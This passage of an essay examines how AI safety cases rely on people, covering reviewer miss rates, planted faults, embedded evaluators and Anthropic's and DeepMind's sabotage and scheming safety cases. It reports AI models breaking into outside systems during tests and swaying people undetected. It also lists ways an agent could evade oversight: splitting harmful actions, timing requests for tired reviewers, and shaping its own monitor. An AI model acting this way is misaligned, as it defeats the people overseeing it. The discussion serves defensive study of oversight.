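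Test results also depend on which pilots take part. Werfelman (2023) reported on a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends testing three to five crews, including some pilots with close to the minimum flying hours and some with more than 3,000. It also recommends excluding test pilots who helped develop the design or the test scenario, and avoiding pre-test training that hints at which failure is coming. A December 2024 GAMA guide covers how to predict crew errors, rate their severity and validate the predictions.

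GAMA also suggests including pilots from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds where practical. A 2020 US law requires the FAA to include foreign airline pilots in some of its evaluations, but several FAA staff told Cardosi and colleagues that differences in training and language would make the results harder to interpret. Explaining why a crew failed would therefore require care. The evaluations should still include foreign pilots, because a safety claim about an aircraft sold worldwide covers them too, and foreign airlines operated both of the aircraft that crashed.

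Testing five crews is usually enough to reveal a very bad design. If a failure would defeat 40% of crews, there is only an 8% chance that all five will cope with it. But if it would defeat 5% of crews, there is a 77% chance that all five will cope and the test won't reveal the problem.

Judging by its published guidance, the FAA has at best partly met five of the seven requests that the NTSB made after the crashes. The other two concerned the 737 MAX itself and a notice to foreign regulators. Manufacturers now have a list of points to verify and industry guides on how to verify them, which partly meets the request for validation methods. But the circular is voluntary, so it does not meet the request for rules that make manufacturers use such methods. The FAA also now tells manufacturers that the number of failures may affect how well a crew performs, which partly addresses the request about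 multiple alerts. The NTSB also asked for standards for cockpit tools that show which problem is most urgent, and for rules requiring these tools. Neither seemed close in 2024, when Cardosi and colleagues still listed "dynamic fault management" as a research gap.

### What a test without failures proves

If nobody fails in n independent trials, the true failure rate may still be above zero. With a failure rate of f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is very small.

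Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that people fail at most 1% of the time. One failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If only five crews are tested and none fails, the bound is 45%. A claim of at most one failure in 100 million, the rate that Cheng and colleagues wanted for automated driving, would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

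The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 30 people each do ten trials, and each person either always makes the mistake or never makes it. Each person's last nine trials then add no information, so the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

Under a pilot scheme in Utah, an AI system from Nolla Health has been allowed since October 2026 to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

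If the physicians find no problems, the first 100 patients would support a bound of about 3% on the rate of bad prescriptions, and all 500 would support about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the reviewers would notice every bad prescription. If they notice only a share d, the bound becomes

3 / (n × d).

At d = 50%, the bounds double to 6% and 1.2%. At d = 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the bounds would be about 22% and 4.4%. Physicians checking a prescription should do much better than 13.6%, but a clean record can't show how much better, because a reviewer who misses every problem also reports none.

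A bound of 1% may be good enough for mild skin treatments, but it would be far too weak for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The weekly sample is better suited to detecting a large change than to proving a low rate. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week (an invented number) and the share of bad ones jumped to 5%, they would have a 95% chance of sampling at least one bad prescription within three weeks.

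### Planting faults to test the reviewers

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Boredom is part of the reason, but even a fully attentive reviewer will miss more. Suppose a reviewer scores each item by how suspicious it looks. Faultless items score 0 on average and faulty ones 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If half the items are faulty, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by flagging everything above 1.5, and misses 7% of the faults. If one item in a hundred is faulty, the cutoff that produces the fewest mistakes rises to about 3, and the reviewer misses about half the faults.

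The reviewer still tells the two kinds apart as well as before. Because faults are so rare, a lower cutoff would cause many false alarms for each miss it prevented. If missing a fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff should go back down to 1.5. Reviewers may not make that adjustment, especially if their employer complains about false alarms and nobody tells them what they missed.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12%. A laboratory test in which half the items are faulty can therefore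 make reviewers look much better than they are at work.

An auditor can estimate d, the share of faults that reviewers catch, by planting faults and counting how many they find. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, d is about 80%, with a margin of error from roughly 67% to 89%. If they also find eight real faults in the same period, there were probably about ten, so about two remain undetected.

Planting too many faults would spoil the measurement because reviewers would start to expect them. But at one planted fault in every 500 items, a team has to review 25,000 items before the auditor has results for 50 faults. The Anthropic experiment avoided creating that expectation by planting only one dangerous command per person.

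Planted faults also have to resemble real ones, and an auditor can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. If reviewers miss a planted fault, someone has to remove it before it does damage. In a scheme like Utah's, a deliberately unsuitable prescription must never reach a pharmacy.

### AI-simulated people

Only simulated people could take part in 300 million trials. Developers already use language models to play the users of AI systems, because doing so is cheap and nobody gets hurt. But running many trials gives a precise estimate of how the simulated people behave, and real people may behave differently.

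Recent comparisons of language models with real people are discouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, gave language models detailed information about individual Americans and had them answer as those people would. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the models' answers and the people's own was only about 0.2 on average. The models' answers also varied less than the people's.

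Too little variation in simulated human behaviour is a serious flaw in a safety test, because accidents often involve unusual behaviour. Suppose people take 8 seconds on average to respond to an alarm, with a standard deviation of 4, and harm follows if they take more than 16. If the times follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people are too slow. A simulation with the right average but half the standard deviation would give about 0.003%, which is roughly 700 times too low.

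*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined AI agents that handle customer-service requests. The agents' success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers made the agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so an auditor cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulating experts is also difficult, as the *TASTE* results showed.

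Newer models may imitate people better, but each new model and each new task needs its own comparison with real people. Simulated people are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a simulated user falls for a misleading message, the auditor can check whether real users do too, but real users may also fall for a message that no simulated user did. Similarly, the shielded robot car was perfectly safe around simulated drivers but had collisions with real ones.

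### Checking assumptions in use

Even a good test with real people covers only the conditions at the time. Once a system is in use, its operators can look for behaviour that the designers did not expect. *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* searched 38,655 confidential incident reports from 2012 to 2022 for words that suggest a startled or surprised crew, and found them in 2,642 reports (6.8%). Reports like these can show that an assumption sometimes fails, and in what circumstances. They cannot show how often it fails per flight, because many incidents go unreported and crews do not report warnings they never noticed.

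Operators also need to know what the designers assumed. An expert committee advised the FAA to pass the assumptions in safety assessments on to airlines, and to use the airlines' feedback to check them. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate existing rules, policy and industry standards on how people interact with aircraft systems. The committee's idea would also suit AI agents. A company whose staff approve an agent's actions could watch for overload if the developer told it that the safety claim assumes no more than, say, 20 requests a day.

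Some checks can run automatically, like the robot monitors that measure how well a human model fits. Others need a rule that is set before there is any pressure to explain away bad results. Suppose a safety case assumes that reviewers miss at most 1% of faults. The developer plants 50 faults each quarter and suspends the claim if reviewers miss two or more. If the true miss rate is 1%, the rule will still trigger by chance in about 9% of quarters. If the rate has risen to 10%, the rule will trigger 97% of the time, but if it has risen to only 3%, the rule will trigger just 44% of the time. A developer who needs to detect small changes has to plant more faults or combine results from several quarters.

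Some events should invalidate an assumption even before new data is available. A new version of the AI system may make different mistakes, a new display may draw attention away from a warning people used to notice, and new users may know less than the people in the test. Under IEEE 3321, developers similarly update the values they assume for road users as a situation develops. An expiry date is also sensible because people can gradually come to trust a system more even when it has not changed.

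### Who audits the AI companies?

Outside organisations have recently begun to place staff inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

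Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment and control, or those of their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for staff to spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

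In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the scheme retreats, perhaps temporarily, from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The limits might also prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under, so readers can judge how far to trust a reassuring report.

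Neither Apollo Research nor Transluce has announced a test of how OpenAI's employees respond to warnings. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) does argue that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself, including how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo's question about detecting a model's reasoning comes closest to such a test, but even if the reasoning is detectable, a monitor has to flag it and someone has to read the alert, understand it and stop the model in time.

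An embedded assessor could test that chain with a drill. With the agreement of a few senior people, the assessor would plant a realistic alert in the company's monitoring system and record whether it reached someone with the authority to stop the model, and how long that took. Ten successful drills would leave an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate, but a single failed drill could expose a weak link that no test of the model would find.

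## What should a safety case for advanced AI say about people?

Before running such a drill, an assessor has to know what the company expects its staff to do when the alert arrives. Companies do not always write this down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer 50% for stating its assumptions because it acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not spell them out.

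### What companies expect of people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The first safeguard it lists is that employees routinely report surprising or worrying behaviour. Another is that a person reviews all code before it enters the company's shared codebases. If a harmful plan spread to hundreds of copies of the model over a few days, Anthropic thinks it likely that "at least some human operator would encounter the piece of unusual information". It expects that staff could then stop the spread in time, because most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible.

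As with pilots and programmers, every step from noticing a problem to acting on it has to work, but Anthropic admits that it put "only modest effort into evaluating the reliability of human reports". For customers outside the company, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond reports that users or researchers chose to send. METR examined a nearly identical report on the same model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

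A few months later, Anthropic's staff failed to notice that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the first incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The tests took place in other organisations' computing environments, so the incidents do not show that employees would overlook sabotage in their daily work. But three months is far longer than the few days that Anthropic's argument allows. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after these and similar incidents.

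Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still relies on the company noticing a model's misbehaviour. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the company's main arguments is that to succeed even once, a model would have to think about its plan so much that Anthropic would catch it at least once. He doubts this, partly because staff already see and tolerate milder misbehaviour, and the dangerous kind may look the same.

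How well code review works depends on whether reviewers can keep up. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that entered Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Suppose a reviewer spends four hours a day on 8 changes, or 30 minutes each. If an agent raises the number of changes to 24, each gets 10 minutes. The company can still truthfully report that a person reviews every change, although reviewers may catch far fewer problems.

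Sometimes the evidence is staff opinion. In February, Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher. None of the employees thought better tools could make it a replacement within three months. But their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so they can't all have been good judges of what it could do.

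Claims about misuse depend on how attackers behave. An imperfect filter may be good enough if attackers give up or the company bans them before they succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of attempts get past a filter and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who keeps trying with one account has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. For an attacker willing to open ten accounts, the chance is 84%. The filter and the ban rate are the same in both cases, so the safety claim depends mostly on how persistent attackers are.

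The filter also has to cover everyone with access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors used Anthropic's models without those filters for eleven months. Most contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, but evidence about how attackers behave when they meet a filter doesn't show that the contractors were safe users.

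### The assumption that ordinary oversight is enough

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on a much broader assumption. The safety case is meant to show that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model could do so only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people oversee it. DeepMind uses tests to argue that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

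The argument for the first requirement includes the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind reasons that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

Six outside reviewers examined this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, April 2026), each working about one day a week for three months. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a developer divides the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. For every division, the developer must state why the smaller claims together are enough. Reviewers look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) at each step, and the case is complete only when no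 credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and made their own list of ways the model could cause harm. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a conclusion has not been established.

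DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" in support of the premise about human oversight. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short analogy with employees. They also offered counter-examples in which companies caused large losses without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

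These incidents count against the premise as worded, but because both were accidents, they are weaker evidence about sabotage. A saboteur would have to find a change that passes review and does this much damage, and such changes are a tiny fraction of those companies approve. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Their third example, the French bank Société Générale, is closer to scheming. A trader there concealed unauthorised bets that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008, but he knew its controls unusually well.

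According to one of the counter-cases, DeepMind's reliance on human oversight is unjustified. DeepMind does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. An AI system can work faster than an employee and produce more than people can read, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired and tend to trust automation. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If the model helps write the software that monitors it, the oversight is no longer independent of the model.

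DeepMind had raised many of these doubts itself. It noted that companies may trust AI more than they trust people, or supervise it less closely to save money. It still described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, and expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

The review has limits too. The reviewers set out to break the case. They judged it as support for a decision to deploy the model, but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to some clarification at the start and a chance to comment on a draft. They make a good case that the premise lacks support, but they did not measure how well DeepMind's staff oversee its models, so they do not show how often oversight would fail. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

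### When every reviewer has the same blind spot

A company that doubts one reviewer can add more, but this helps only if they miss different things. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose every reviewer misses the same 5% of faults, perhaps because they all learned the same checklist. Each still misses 10% overall, but about 5% of faults now get past all three, fifty times as many as before, and adding reviewers would not bring this below 5%.

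Counting the faults that two reviewers both miss can reveal the problem, but measuring each reviewer's own miss rate cannot, because that rate is 10% with or without the blind spot. Among 200 planted faults, two independent reviewers would both miss about 2, whereas two with this blind spot would both miss 10 or 11.

Shared blind spots also weaken the argument that a company needs to catch a saboteur only once. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered at least 10% of prompts by most users of its coding agent. Suppose a plan needs 50 harmful prompts, and the monitoring checks a random 10% of prompts and recognises every harmful one it checks. The plan then has a 0.5% chance of escaping notice. But if there is a 5% chance that neither the monitor nor the staff would recognise this kind of harm, the plan's chance of escaping notice rises to about 5.5%. Even if the plan needed 500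 harmful prompts, that chance would not fall below 5%.

AI reviewers can share a blind spot with the AI they review. Anthropic's automatic code review uses Claude to check code that Claude may have written. Anthropic looked for signs that its models covered for one another when grading or monitoring each other's work and found none, though people read only some of the transcripts. Even models that never cover for one another may overlook the same faults because their training is similar.

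### Replacing trust with a measurement

Some of the people behind the DeepMind review later tried to write a better claim. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a company, RobotCorp, that makes workplace robots and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. Its safety case at first borrowed DeepMind's assumption that oversight designed for people would also work on AI. The researchers withdrew the assumption because it included no measurable quantity, and they write that an argument that cannot fail doesn't help the case.

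The new claim is that RobotCorp's checks prevent or detect at least a share E of harmful changes before they enter the product, without too many false alarms. The claim assumes an opponent, the agent, that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows how the review works, and can spread an attack over many separate changes, but can't alter the system that runs the checks.

The claim does not require reviewers to outsmart this agent. Every change must pass the checks, which include several automated tools chosen because they miss different problems. Another check covers the agent's changes together, to find attacks that no single change reveals. Two people review any change that affects safety. Neither is the engineer who gave the agent the task, and they don't see the agent's explanation until they have formed a first opinion. A tool that the agent helped to build does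 not count as an independent check.

RobotCorp aims to keep the probability that three months of the agent's work will cause unacceptable harm, such as a death, below 1 in 10,000. It allots a quarter of this, 1 in 40,000, to scheming. Barrett and colleagues have not yet set a value for E, but an example shows what it might have to be. If the agent makes one serious attempt in the three months, and physical limits on the robot prevent 99% of the harm from bad code that gets through, the checks may miss at most one attempt in 400. Supporting this with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 planted attacks without a miss. If the physical limits prevent only 90% of the harm, the number rises to about 12,000.

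RobotCorp is fictional, and its safety case lists nearly all the evidence for the new checks as still to be gathered. The researchers have shown that such a claim can be written so that tests could refute it, but they have not shown that any company could meet it.

### An example of a claim about people

A safety case that makes a claim about people should identify them and the conditions they work in, give the evidence for the claim, and state how wrong the claim can be before the conclusion changes. It should also give the claim an end date and list the events that would end it sooner. In the following example, an AI agent maintains a company's computer systems, and a filter blocks any risky action, such as deleting data, until an engineer approves it. The numbers are invented.

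| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the agent requests a damaging action that the filter has stopped, the engineer on duty refuses at least 90% of the time. |
| People | The 40 trained engineers on the duty rota. Nobody reviews a task that they gave the agent themselves. |
| Conditions | Each engineer gets at most 20 requests per shift. The display explains what the action would do, using software that the agent cannot change. The action waits until the engineer decides, and nobody is penalised for refusing. |
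| Evidence | Over three months, auditors hid 300 damaging requests among about 45,000 ordinary ones. Engineers refused 282. Software cancelled the other 18. |
| Effect if wrong | The safety case fails if engineers refuse fewer than 84% of damaging requests. |
| End of validity | The claim expires after three months. It ends sooner if the agent's model, tools or permissions change, if the display changes, if engineers get more than 20 requests per shift, or if they approve more than 30 of the next 300 planted requests. Until the company renews the claim, the agent may suggest risky actions but not carry them out. |

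The engineers refused 94% of the planted requests, which supports a true refusal rate of at least about 91% with 95% confidence if the results are independent. The required rate of 84% comes from the rest of the safety case. Suppose the agent attempts 20 damaging actions a year, and the company can tolerate four going through because it can repair the damage from backups. The filter stops 19 and misses one, so the engineers can approve at most three of the 19 and must refuse at least 16, or 84%.

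At a refusal rate of 90%, about 2.9 damaging actions a year go through. At 76%, the best rate in the approval experiments described earlier, the number would be about 5.6, and the safety case would fail. At 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, it would be about 17. The company therefore has to test its own engineers instead of using a figure from elsewhere.

The claim has at least five defeaters:

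1. Some damaging requests may fool every engineer. Auditors can check whether the 18 approved requests had something in common, and testers can keep inventing new kinds after learning which ones failed. A kind that nobody has thought of may still get through.
2. The agent may wait until an engineer is tired. The company should compare refusal rates at the start and end of shifts, and use the lower one.
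3. The agent may divide a damaging action into several harmless-looking requests. This claim does not cover that, so the safety case needs another check, such as RobotCorp's analysis of all the agent's changes together.
4. Engineers may be alert only because they know about the planted requests. Auditors then have to keep planting them for as long as the claim is in force.
5. The agent may have helped to write the filter or the display. If so, the company needs independent evidence that both work.

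The wording also lets people discover if the claim is false. By contrast, "Engineers review all risky actions" could be true even if the engineers approved every action.

The person who reads the safety case and decides whether to deploy the system can also make mistakes. Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether decision-makers understand the safety case. In one test, an examiner plants an error in the safety case and asks the decision-maker to find it. In another, the examiner changes a fact, such as how well the oversight performs, and asks which claims would then fail. Nobody has yet tried these tests on a decision-maker, so it isn't known whether passing them leads to better decisions.

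### Drop, weaken, test or limit

A developer who finds an unsupported assumption about people can sometimes remove the need for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes technical controls the company is building to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Once these controls work, this part of its safety argument will no longer depend on employees being careful. RobotCorp's safety case similarly includes physical limits on the robot that no software can override.

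Technical measures also depend on assumptions. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. Still, engineers can check a network connection before every test, which is much easier than checking in advance whether an employee will notice something strange.

Weakening the assumption is easier, if the rest of the system can compensate. In the example, the company could assume that engineers refuse only half of the damaging requests. It would then have to improve the filter, make the agent attempt fewer damaging actions or make more of the damage repairable. A weaker assumption is more likely to be true, but it can still be false if the agent finds a request that fools everyone.

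Testing is most useful when mistakes are common enough to measure and the damage can be repaired, because no practical number of trials can show that people almost never fail.

The remaining option is to limit what the system may do. The company could let the agent delete files that have backups but not the backups themselves. It could also start with a few users and add more as evidence accumulates, which is Utah's approach to AI prescriptions. Limits make the system less useful, which is probably why companies prefer to rely on an approval button. But when harm would be irreversible, limits and technical barriers seem much safer than a claim about human vigilance that nobody can test to the necessary standard.

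None of this requires removing people altogether. In a consensus that grew out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries include human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to check whether that oversight works.

One way to apply the principle is to choose which decisions a person must make. The agent handles routine, reversible steps alone, and a person decides when the stakes are high, the intention is unclear or the action can't be undone. This saves people's attention for the decisions where they can help most, but the safety case then depends on choosing those decisions correctly. If the software wrongly classes a dangerous action as routine, nobody will review it, however careful the engineers are.

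### Would every safety case fail?

Perhaps no developer could meet these demands. Even aviation, which has far more experience with safety analysis, does not require a measured success rate for crews. An AI company may replace its model every few months, before it can finish testing how people respond to it. If the standard is impossible, developers may ignore it or produce paperwork that only appears to meet it.

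Not every assumption needs this much evidence. If the safety case would hold even if engineers approved every request, the developer doesn't need to know how often they refuse. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that many of its claims would fail if its models were good at acting covertly. Readers therefore know to examine first the claim that the models are not good at this. A developer could likewise state which claims about staff the rest of its safety case depends on.

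A safety case that fails to support one decision may also support a more limited one. Barrett and colleagues concluded that RobotCorp did not have the evidence to deploy its agent, so they asked instead whether the company should pay for the missing safeguards and tests. In the approval example, a refusal rate of 76% would be too low for the agent as planned, but might be enough for an agent with fewer permissions.

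Some evidence can't be obtained, especially about rare catastrophes. A developer can then say that the claim is a judgement, explain who made it and why, and describe what would change it. A stated judgement is less satisfying than a measured rate, but more useful than a precise number based on an untested assumption. Stating it doesn't oblige anyone to accept the risk. If nobody can show that people would stop a catastrophe, that is a reason to limit the system rather than assume they would.

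The objection is stronger when applied to incentives. The reviewers of DeepMind's case worried that criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases. DeepMind opened its assumption about human oversight to criticism by writing it down, and a competitor that published nothing would have avoided that criticism. Demanding evidence about people could therefore make safety cases rarer, unless regulators or customers also require them from companies that would rather not publish.
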